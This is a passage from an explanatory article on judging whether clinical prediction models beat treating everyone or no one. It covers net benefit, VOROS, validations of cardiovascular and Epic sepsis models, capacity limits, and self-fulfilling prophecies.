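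The Applicability Area adds up the width of this range over all cut-offs. At a threshold of 10%, the running example's original cut-off is useful at prevalences from 4% to 28%, a width of 24 percentage points. Its lenient cut-off is useful from 6.5% to 52.6%, a width of 46 percentage points. But the original has the higher net benefit at a prevalence of 10%. Much of the lenient cut-off's extra width comes from prevalences the clinic will never have, where it is only slightly better than treating everyone.

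Liu and colleagues tested the measure on a diabetes dataset, where the model with the largest area ranked only 23rd of 40 by AUROC. That ranking mixes different decisions, because the 40 models were five algorithms, each evaluated at eight ratios of benefit to harm. A fairer comparison holds the ratio at 1. The XGBoost model then had the largest area, 0.286, and an AUROC of 0.795, while logistic regression had an area of 0.252 and an AUROC of 0.835. The two measures still disagree, but by less than the rank of 23rd suggests.

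Some of the reported areas are also hard to explain. In a kidney disease dataset, several models with an AUROC of 1.000 had an area of zero, although by the formulas above, any operating point above the diagonal is useful at some prevalence. A burden from the test itself could reduce the area to zero, but the paper does not give a value for this burden.

Ratigan and Cowen's volume over the ROC surface (VOROS) extends their calculation of how much of ROC space is worse than the better trivial classifier, so that it also applies to models. The calculation depends on the share of the maximum possible cost that comes from false positives, m/(1 + m). For each value of this share, they measure how much of ROC space has a higher expected cost than the model's best operating point. The VOROS is the average of these areas. In the running example, the share is one half at a threshold of 10%. The model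 is then better than 87.5% of ROC space, and either trivial classifier is better than 50%.

The better trivial classifier already averages about 0.81, so a VOROS of 0.85 is much less impressive than it sounds. The share also does not show what changed. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025) warn in *Partial VOROS* that it is not comparable between datasets with different prevalences. They extend the measure to hospital alarms that must reach a minimum precision. On the ROC plot, the line for that minimum is the same as the line a model must be above to beat treat-none at a threshold equal to the minimum. In a South Korean survey, the median minimum precision that doctors wanted was 28.5%, which is higher than the running example's 22.9%.

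Ratigan and Cowen illustrate the VOROS with two models for detecting credit card fraud. They assume that 0.1% to 1% of transactions are fraudulent and that missing a fraud costs 500 to 5,000 times as much as a false alarm. Under these assumptions, the first model has the higher VOROS (0.901 against 0.896), although its AUROC is lower (0.795 against 0.853). The better trivial classifier has a VOROS of 0.869.

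However, the paper combines these limits incorrectly. Its assumptions allow false positives to account for 2% to 67% of the maximum cost, but the reported volumes cover only about 17% to 25%. The first model is better when false positives account for less than about 22%, and the second is better above that. The example shows that selecting a model by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice, but the stated assumptions do not determine which model is better.

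### When the utilities themselves are uncertain

Another approach is to assign a probability distribution to the utilities and calculate expected utility over it. The calculation depends on when the decision-maker learns the true utilities.

Suppose half of a department's doctors consider finding one cancer worth nine unneeded biopsies, and the other half consider it worth three. Their thresholds are 10% and 25%. Per 1,000 patients, the model in the running example finds 80 cancers and leads to 270 unneeded biopsies. Its gain over biopsying no one, measured in unneeded biopsies, is 80 × 9 − 270 = 450 for the first group and 80 × 3 − 270 = −30 for the second.

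If the department has to set one policy for everyone, only the average benefit and average harm matter, because expected utility is linear in both. The average benefit equals the harm of six unneeded biopsies, which gives a threshold of 1/7, or 14.3%. The model's average gain is 210, compared with 0 for biopsying no one and −300 for biopsying everyone, so the model is the best of the three. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 17.5%, which is wrong for this decision.

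If the doctors can follow their own preferences, the first group should use the model and the second should biopsy no one, which gives an average gain of 225. The whole distribution of utilities then matters, because it determines how many doctors will use the model.

### What an average hides

The second group of doctors would lose by using the model, even though it has the best average of the three policies. The same problem can occur with the bounded Brier score. In the 2017 counterexample, the specific test is better than treating everyone when averaged over thresholds from 5% to 20%, but worse at every threshold below 11.6%. A clinic with a 5% threshold that chose the test for its average would lose the equivalent of 60 true positives per 1,000 patients.

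Narrowing the range makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A developer can check whether any clinic in the range would lose. For a yes-or-no test, this only requires calculating m at the lowest prevalence with the highest threshold (the largest m) and at the highest prevalence with the lowest threshold (the smallest m). If both values lie between LR− and LR+, the test beats both trivial classifiers in every clinic in the range.

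In the running example, LR− is 0.29 and LR+ is 2.67. With a prevalence of exactly 10% and thresholds from 5% to 20%, m runs from 0.47 to 2.25. This range lies between the two likelihood ratios, so every clinic gains from using the model. If prevalence could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, m would run from 0.30 to 4.75. Clinics that combine a low prevalence with a high threshold could then have an m above 2.67, in which case they should treat no one rather than use the model.

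## How often published and deployed models beat the trivial classifiers

Most published validation studies do not show whether a model beats treating everyone or treating no one. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the final report of a Tufts Medical Center project, describes a registry of 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease. Of these models, 58% had no published test on new patients. Of 1,846 published tests of the others, 91% reported an AUROC and 53% reported some measure of calibration, but few reported net benefit. The Tufts researchers therefore ran their own tests.

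### Cardiovascular models in trial data

The researchers matched 108 models to data from clinical trials, which gave 158 external validations. The models predict outcomes after acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina), outcomes in heart failure, or a first cardiovascular event in the general population. In 132 of the validations, the researchers could calculate net benefit for the model exactly as published. They used three decision thresholds: half the trial's outcome rate, the rate itself, and twice the rate. If 10% of patients have the event, these thresholds are 5%, 10% and 20%. The running example beats both trivial classifiers at all three.

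Few of the real models did as well. The table shows how often a model was worse than the better of the two trivial classifiers. The last row combines the other four.

| Type of model | Validations | Worse at half the outcome rate | Worse at the outcome rate | Worse at twice the outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 28 | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| Acute heart failure | 14 | 29% | 29% | 57% |
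| Chronic heart failure | 28 | 64% | 4% | 43% |
| First cardiovascular event | 62 | 66% | 8% | 50% |
| All | 132 | 55% | 8% | 44% |

The middle threshold is the easiest test, because any operating point above the diagonal beats both trivial classifiers there. The model beat both at this threshold in 113 of the 132 validations (86%). At the other two thresholds, one of the trivial classifiers is already a good policy, and a model with poor calibration or weak discrimination can easily do worse.

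The model was at least as good as the better trivial classifier at all three thresholds in only 22 of the 132 validations (17%). The journal version of the study, *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* by Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), reports that 91% of models carried a risk of harm, meaning a net benefit below that of the better trivial classifier. This is higher than the 83% implied by the first result because it covers every threshold from half to twice the outcome rate, and so includes models that pass at the three thresholds but fail somewhere between them.

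A model that is harmful at a threshold of half the outcome rate may still be a good choice for a doctor whose threshold is close to the outcome rate, so neither figure is the share of models that are useless. The 17% includes validations in which the model only matched a trivial classifier at one or more thresholds, so fewer than 17% beat both trivial classifiers at all three. Both figures count how often models fell short but don't measure by how much.

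A good AUROC was not enough to avoid harm. Among the validations with an AUROC of at least 0.7, half were free of harm at all three thresholds, compared with 9% of those with a lower AUROC. Calibration made a similar difference. When the average error in predicted risk was less than 30% of the outcome rate, 52% were free of harm, compared with 10% when it was larger. Only eight validations combined a high AUROC with a small error, and seven of those were free of harm. (The Tufts text describes the error in these eight as large, but that is impossible given its other counts.)

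### How much updating helped

The researchers then recalibrated the models to the trial populations. Correcting only the intercept raised the share of validations without harm at the three thresholds from 17% to 40%. Correcting both the intercept and the slope raised it to 66%. Re-estimating the effect of every predictor did not improve it further.

The slope mattered because most of the models made predictions that were too extreme. The median calibration slope was 0.84 for acute coronary syndrome, 0.87 for acute heart failure, 0.62 for first cardiovascular events and 0.46 for chronic heart failure. Such predictions can do harm at decision thresholds both above and below the outcome rate, as in the simulations by Van Calster and Vickers. An intercept correction moves all the predictions in the same direction, so it does not correct the slope.

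Correcting the intercept eliminated harm when the threshold was set at the outcome rate. At that threshold, a model can do harm only if its operating point is below the diagonal. When a model's predictions are far too high or too low, the cut-off falls near one end of the ROC curve, where even a small dip below the diagonal is enough to cause harm. The correction moves the cut-off back towards the middle of the curve.

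The 66% is probably optimistic, because the researchers fitted the corrections to the same trials in which they measured net benefit. Still, models for first cardiovascular events had more than a 20% chance of doing harm at half or twice the outcome rate, even after the researchers re-estimated every predictor's effect.

### What the trial sample can support

The trials were a convenience sample, and the researchers could test only models whose predictors the trials had recorded. For acute coronary syndrome, that was 23 of 269 models. The 17% is therefore not an estimate for all published cardiovascular models.

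Trials also tend to enrol a narrower range of patients than ordinary clinics treat, which makes it harder for any model to distinguish patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. Gulati and colleagues found that the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trials, and they attribute about half of the fall to the narrower mix of patients. Some of the models would probably do better in a more varied population.

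The three thresholds may also be the wrong ones. They are multiples of the outcome rate rather than values that doctors chose for particular treatments, and the Tufts researchers call them arbitrary. If the threshold for a treatment is close to the average risk, the results are much more encouraging than the 17%. The researchers advise using models of typical quality mainly for such decisions, especially where a hospital cannot recalibrate.

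### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model runs in hundreds of US hospitals, whereas many of the models in the Tufts registry are rarely used in practice. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of the model in 2018. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's cut-off triggers an alert.

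In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on 38,455 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.63. They used a cut-off of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). Their counts give this confusion matrix:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
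|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 | 12.1% |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 | 5.4% |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 | 6.6% |

Hoessly compares the threshold with the two event rates in the last column, so the alert is useful at thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%. "Acting" here means assessing a patient for sepsis. The alert is worth using if the maximum number of false alarms a hospital would accept to find one case is between about 7 and 17. At a threshold of 5%, which allows 19 false alarms per case, the alert's net benefit is 0.014, compared with 0.017 for assessing every patient. At 15%, letting the score trigger no assessments would be better than following it.

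The gain is small even inside the interval. At a threshold of 10%, it is equivalent to one extra true positive for every 237 hospitalisations. The model's relative utility is at most 0.16.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich. The company said that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. It also said that each health system has to set its own cut-off.

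Epic is right that the best cut-off depends on who will respond to the alert and how many false alarms they will accept. A higher cut-off would probably raise the PPV and make the model useful at some thresholds above 12.1%, although it would miss even more than the current 67% of cases. But a rapid response team that accepts more false alarms to catch more cases has a low threshold, and below 5.4% the model at this cut-off is worse than assessing everyone because it misses too many cases.

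The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers consider imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The definition affects the useful interval because it determines which flagged patients count as true positives and how common sepsis is.

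### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, gradient-boosted decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each fine-tuned it: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model flagged 60% of encounters with sepsis before the sepsis began.

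| Site | AUROC | Prevalence | PPV | NPV | Useful interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 98% | 2% to 13% |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 97% | 3% to 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 99% | 1% to 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 99% | 1% to 20% |

The paper does not report the useful intervals, which are calculated here from its rounded predictive values. Each site's interval applies only to the cut-off with 60% sensitivity. Calculating the lower limits from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity instead gives about 1.5% for Emory and 0.8% for MetroHealth.

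MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but a lower upper limit than OHSU. The model's false positive rate was 4% at MetroHealth and 12% at OHSU, so its positive likelihood ratio was three times as high at MetroHealth (15 against 5). But the odds of sepsis were almost four times as high at OHSU, so a patient with an alert was still more likely to have sepsis there. With a threshold of 23%, a doctor should follow the alert at OHSU and ignore it at MetroHealth. With a threshold of 2%, the alert is useful at MetroHealth, but assessing everyone is better at OHSU.

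The gains do not rise with the AUROCs either. At a threshold of 10%, the gain over assessing no one is about 26 true positives per 1,000 encounters at OHSU and 14 at Emory. It is about 6 at both MetroHealth and Michigan, the sites with the highest and lowest AUROC. Sepsis is so rare at MetroHealth that even a perfect model would gain only 18 per 1,000.

The second version was better than the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, the first had a PPV of 7% to 14%, so its useful intervals ended much lower. A hospital cannot simply copy another's cut-off, because the score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three sites.

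These results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% elsewhere. The model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded first-hour scores for patients without one. A hospital that relied on the alert would get no warning for patients who developed sepsis that early. Counting them as missed would raise the lower limit of Michigan's useful interval from 2% to about 4%.

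### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran the second version during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals, with its scores hidden from clinicians. They compared the scores with three definitions: Sepsis-3, which is common in research and which the model was trained to predict; SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which was designed for public health surveillance.

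| Definition | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% |

The PPVs are for cut-offs that balance sensitivity against specificity. Under Sepsis-3, the cut-off was 9, sensitivity was 82.4% and the alert was useful at thresholds from about 0.7% to 11.4%. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but a doctor with a threshold of 10% would find the alert useful only under Sepsis-3. People who define sepsis differently can therefore disagree about whether the alert is useful, even if they accept the same scores, cut-off and threshold.

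Dutta and colleagues also drew decision curves, which showed a net benefit only at low risk thresholds. Poor calibration may be part of the reason, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Recalibration could correct that, but it could not make the highest-scoring patients more likely to have sepsis. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any cut-off, so at risk thresholds above 50%, no cut-off would make the alert better than assessing no one.

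### One hospital stay or one alert

All of these intervals come from counting each hospital stay as a single test, which is positive if the score ever crosses the cut-off before sepsis begins. Clinicians see individual alerts, so Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same cut-offs, counting every 15-minute score as a separate test.

| Unit of analysis | PPV across the four sites | Number to assess per true positive |
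|---|---|---|
| Whole encounter | 13% to 26% | 4 to 8 |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% to 4% | 24 to 69 |
| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 3% to 5% | 21 to 35 |
| Each score, sepsis at any time in the stay | 13% to 26% | 4 to 8 |

The right unit of analysis depends on what the alert is supposed to prompt. With a 4-hour horizon, the useful range of thresholds ends at about 1.4% at Michigan and 4% at Emory. A doctor with a 5% threshold should therefore not act on a single high score if the action is only worthwhile when sepsis is less than four hours away. The same doctor could reasonably put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, because 13% to 26% of high scores come from patients who go on to develop sepsis.

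The 4-hour figures are harsh in some respects. At Michigan, the first correct alert came a median of 7.3 hours before sepsis, so more than half of these alerts count as false positives on a 4-hour horizon. Four high scores in an hour also count as four tests, although a nurse is unlikely to re-examine a patient every 15 minutes.

The whole-encounter figures can overstate performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version, without local fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. When each hospitalisation was scored once, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, with a useful interval of 1.5% to 14.5%. When each prediction was scored separately, with an 8-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every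 true one.

Tuttle and colleagues trace the difference partly to how the first analysis selects scores. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts, while for patients without sepsis it uses the highest score in the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so the model had less time to raise a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the resulting AUROC does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision. The same objection applies to a useful interval calculated from these rates, because clinicians deciding whether to act on a score don't know when sepsis will begin.

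Hospitals often silence an alert for several hours after it fires, to spare clinicians repeated alarms. In the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. This is probably because patients who develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, which suppresses the alerts that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced alerts at their four sites, but the PPV stayed low.

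### Other Epic models

Epic sells models for several outcomes, including sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of independent tests published up to August 2025. The review included 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic model | Pooled AUROC | AUROC reported by Epic |
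|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Results differ widely between hospitals. For sepsis, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites, nine of them from a single study. A hospital therefore cannot assume it will get the pooled AUROC, and even if it did, that value would not show whether the model was worth using.

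To tell whether a model beats the trivial classifiers, a reader needs an operating point. Patel and colleagues list operating points from only nine of the 22 studies, and both predictive values from only four. One of the four tested the deterioration model in surgical patients. At a cut-off of 41, the PPV was 6% and the NPV was 99%, so the useful interval was roughly 1% to 6%. Raising the cut-off to 54 raised the upper end to about 14%. This model had the best pooled AUROC among those with several studies, but at the lower cut-off it was useful only to hospitals that would accept at least 16 false alarms to find one patient who deteriorates.

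A second Michigan study, from 2024, tested the first sepsis model at the same cut-off of 6. It found a sensitivity of 38%, a PPV of 8% and a prevalence of 4.9%. These figures give a useful interval of about 4% to 8%, narrower than in the earlier study.

Such figures need checking before use. For the end-of-life model in patients with metastatic cancer, the list gives a PPV of 38% and an NPV of 54%. The event rate would then be higher among unflagged patients (46%) than among flagged ones (38%), which is impossible with the sensitivity of 63% and specificity of 70% in the same row. At the study's prevalence of 23%, that sensitivity and specificity imply an NPV of about 86%. The list also gives the negative likelihood ratio upside down, as specificity / (1 − sensitivity), so anyone comparing it with the slope m has to invert it first.

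### How researchers report clinical utility

Cancer research has a similar gap. *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (Whittle, Legha and colleagues, 2026) examined 287 studies of cancer prediction models published in June and July 2023. Only 89 included an external validation, and of these, 57 (64%) assessed calibration and 33 (37%) assessed clinical utility. Three of the 287 studies tested an existing model without also developing a new one, so most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own models.

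When researchers publish decision curves, they usually read them correctly. In a 2019 review of a sample of such papers, 92% interpreted the curves correctly and 81% clearly stated which clinical decision the model was for. The most common problem reported was optimism (overestimated performance due to overfitting). Among studies that had corrected their model's performance for it, 61% did not make clear whether they had also corrected the decision curve.

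A paper that states the decision still needs to justify the range of thresholds it plots. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* lists plotting too wide a range as the second error. A curve for a cancer model does not need to include a threshold of 80%, because no reasonable person would insist on an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

The sepsis studies have a related problem with cut-offs. Wong and colleagues chose a cut-off with 60% sensitivity so that they could compare sites. Dutta and colleagues highlighted the cut-off that best balances sensitivity and specificity, which is right only for a threshold close to the prevalence, about 3% under Sepsis-3. A hospital that would accept 32 false alarms to find one case could use that cut-off. A hospital that would accept only nine needs a higher one, and would have to recalculate the useful interval from the PPV and NPV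 at that higher cut-off.

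## Other comparators, limited capacity and the effects of acting on predictions

Treating everyone and treating no one are the minimum comparators, but few departments strictly follow either rule. Doctors usually select patients by judgement or with an older score, so a new model has to beat that practice by enough to cover its own costs. The calculations so far assume that staff can act on every flagged patient, that acting benefits every patient with the event equally, and that using the model does not change the outcomes it predicts.

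### Current practice as a point in ROC space

Any practice that selects some patients and not others has an operating point, even if no one has written down its rules. Suppose the urologists in the running example, relying on their own judgement, would biopsy 70 of the 100 men with cancer and 135 of the 900 without. Their practice is at (0.15, 0.70). The model at (0.30, 0.80) is better only if it lies above the iso-utility line through that point:

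0.80 > 0.70 + m × (0.30 − 0.15)

This requires m to be below 0.67, which at a prevalence of 10% means a threshold below 6.9%. The same threshold follows from the counts. Switching from the urologists to the model detects 10 more cancers and adds 135 unneeded biopsies, and 10/145 is 6.9%.

| Threshold | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of the urologists | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
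| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.013 | 0.036 | −0.125 | 0 |

The model beats both trivial classifiers at thresholds from 3.1% to 22.9%, but it improves on the urologists only in the lowest part of that range. Changing the cut-off would not help much, because the urologists do better than the strict, original and lenient cut-offs at thresholds between 6.9% and 30.8%. The urologists' operating point is hard to measure in practice, because men who never have a biopsy may have undetected cancers.

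Some researchers do include current practice in their decision curves. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reproduces a decision curve plot for a model that predicts which patients will not recover from a first episode of psychosis. The plot compares the model with the two trivial classifiers and a simple clinical rule based on how long the psychosis has gone untreated. The model has a higher net benefit than all three.

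When a new model would replace an older one, the two can be compared at the same sensitivity without choosing a threshold, because the one with fewer false positives is better however much harm a false positive does. Wong and colleagues compared the two Epic sepsis models this way. They also checked whether the alerts came before doctors began to suspect sepsis, which they dated from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Measured against that earlier time, the new model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, but the median warning time at Oregon Health & Science University fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4, and at least a quarter of the correct alerts there gave almost no warning. An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating counts as a true positive but adds nothing to current practice.

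### The cost of running a model

The test tradeoff compares a model's gain with the burden of assessing each patient. A full account also includes the time staff spend on alerts and the alerts they ignore. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) note in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* that the many false positives from NEWS2, a score based on vital signs, contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts because too many are false.

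Suppose a department with a threshold of 20% has been biopsying no one and adopts the model from the running example. The department is willing to do up to 200 of the extra blood tests the model needs, or up to 100 nurse reviews of alerts, to find one cancer. Doctors dismiss a quarter of the alerts at random.

| | True positives per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Gain over treating no one | +12.5 |
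| Blood tests for 1,000 patients | −5.0 |
| Nurse reviews of 350 alerts | −3.5 |
| A quarter of alerts dismissed | −3.1 |
| Remaining gain | +0.9 |

Licence fees and maintenance worth more than one cancer found per 1,000 patients would make the model worse than doing nothing. These costs are largely fixed, so the cost per patient is lower in a hospital that sees more patients. They also reduce the benefit of a model that replaces existing practice. At a threshold of 5%, the running example's advantage over the urologists is worth 2.9 true positives per 1,000 patients, and the blood tests alone would cost more than that.

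*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) gives a financial version. It uses records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 5% of which led to readmission through the emergency department. In the simulation, a clinician sees up to eight high-risk patients every Monday and prevents 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise occur among them. Over 847 days, the clinician costs $72,600. Using HOSPITAL, an existing readmission score, to choose the patients saves $125,240 in readmission costs, for a net gain of $52,640. If the clinician prevented only 5% of readmissions, the saving would halve and the programme would lose about $10,000, even though the score's accuracy would be unchanged.

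### When only K patients can be treated

Adding up net benefit over patients assumes that the decisions are independent, so that one man's biopsy does not prevent another's. This fails if the department has only 100 biopsy slots for its 1,000 patients. Treating everyone is then impossible. With K slots and N patients, the feasible policies lie on or to the left of this line in ROC space:

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = K/N

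In the running example, the line runs from (0, 1) to (0.11, 0). It crosses the diagonal at (0.10, 0.10), the expected result of filling the 100 slots by lottery. The lottery finds 10 cancers on average and has a tenth of the net benefit of treating everyone. The lottery replaces treating everyone as the comparator when the threshold is below the prevalence. If the threshold is higher than the prevalence, leaving the slots empty is better than a lottery.

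The triage already in place is a harder comparator. If the department filled its slots at random from the 140 men flagged at the model's strict cut-off, 50 of whom have cancer, it would find about 36 cancers. If it filled them at random from the 205 men the urologists would have chosen, it would find about 34. The model was worse than the urologists at a threshold of 10% when biopsies were unlimited, but it is slightly better when they are limited. When the number of biopsies is fixed, finding more cancers is better at any threshold, though the threshold still matters for deciding whether to fill a slot.

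*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit a model can achieve under such limits. It distinguishes an absolute constraint, such as only three intensive-care beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Conversion recovers some of the lost net benefit but makes each false positive worse. A patient at moderate risk might therefore warrant an ordinary intensive-care bed but not a converted one.

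Capacity also varies from day to day. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated the use of a model at Stanford Hospital that predicts death within 12 months. A high score prompts advance care planning, a conversation that records what care a patient wants. An experienced nurse judged 29% of 178 patients suitable for this conversation. The researchers assumed that it saves $8,472 for a suitable patient and wastes $3,324 for an unsuitable one, which implies a threshold of 28%. Offering it to everyone is then hardly better than offering it to no one, while using the model saves about $1,370 per patient if staff follow up every alert.

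| Limit on follow-up | Share of that gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients decline or cannot take part | Just under 75% |
| One conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| Conversations take four days to arrange on average | 62.5% |
| Three a day, two days to arrange, 10% cannot take part | About 66% |
| The same, with half of the missed patients reached after discharge | 76% |

Reaching half of the missed patients after discharge added more benefit than having one extra conversation a day in hospital, whatever the starting capacity. The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity because the daily limit applied only to true positives. In a real hospital, conversations with unsuitable patients would also use up slots.

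The simulation by Mišić and colleagues does let false positives take up slots. It compares HOSPITAL and LACE, another existing score, with two new models, one of which uses blood test results:

| Model | AUROC | Readmitted patients seen, Mondays only | Readmitted patients seen, Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, with blood tests | 0.85 | 258 | 672 |
| New, without blood tests | 0.73 | 155 | 502 |
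| LACE | 0.74 | 91 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | 86 | 437 |

On the Monday schedule, the clinician sees about 850 patients with any of the models. If these patients were chosen at random, about 43 would later be readmitted. The new model without blood tests does much better than LACE, even though its AUROC is slightly lower and their net benefits at a 10% threshold are nearly the same (0.0053 and 0.0050). It does better because its predictions are available from the day of surgery. The two existing scores require the length of stay, so the clinician can use them only on the day of discharge and misses everyone who goes home on a day other than Monday. The advantage of the best model shrinks as capacity grows, and would disappear if the clinician could see everyone.

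### When high risk does not mean high benefit

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, so a model that mostly finds the patients with least to gain looks better than it is. Suppose the 80 cancers found in the running example are mostly in older men, and finding them is worth, on average, half what the department assumed when it set its 10% threshold. They then count as 40 true positives, and the gain over biopsying no one falls from 50 to 10 per 1,000 patients.

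The benefit of a treatment meant to prevent an event depends on how much it lowers the risk. Manski therefore gives each patient two probabilities of illness, one under each treatment, and compares the treatments' expected welfare. This reduces to comparing one risk with the patient's threshold in two special cases, when the aggressive treatment always prevents the disease and when it never affects whether the disease occurs but makes it less severe.

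A threshold also works if treatment lowers every patient's risk by the same proportion and the utilities are the same for everyone. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and an 8% risk by 2, so the patients at highest risk gain most. But suppose a different treatment lowers one patient's risk from 40% to 38% and a second patient's from 15% to 5%, and its side effects are as bad as a five-point rise in risk. Only the second patient should have it, although a risk model would rank the first patient higher.

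Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues point out that fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. A model of survival would rank these patients correctly by prognosis but would not identify who benefits from treatment. The researchers recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment, or the treatment effect itself. Such models need large, detailed randomised trials, or observational data that record every factor affecting both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

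### Predictions that make themselves come true

Using a model can change who gets treated and therefore who has the event. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients by changing their treatment and still discriminate well afterwards. They imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis.

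Suppose there are 200 patients, and radiotherapy extends survival only for those with fast-growing tumours. The numbers here are invented:

| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Following the model means withholding radiotherapy from the patients who need it, and 20 more of them die within six months. Their deaths widen the gap between the two groups, so AUROC rises. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

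Conversely, a model that helps patients can appear to perform worse once it is used. Suppose no one receives a preventive drug, and 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack. The hospital then starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their heart attacks to 15. AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug prevents some of the heart attacks the model predicted. The PPV falls from 30% to 15%, so a hospital with a threshold of 20% that recalculated the useful interval from the new data would wrongly stop using the model.

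Calibration does not solve the problem. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but survival is now 20%, and a calibration check would detect the difference. If the hospital then recalibrated the model to the new data, the predictions would be accurate but the harm would continue. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, because it either left every group's treatment unchanged or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

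Their proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no predictor and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of this setting, harmful models could raise AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. It is still unknown how often this happens with real models, which use many predictors and replace more varied practice.

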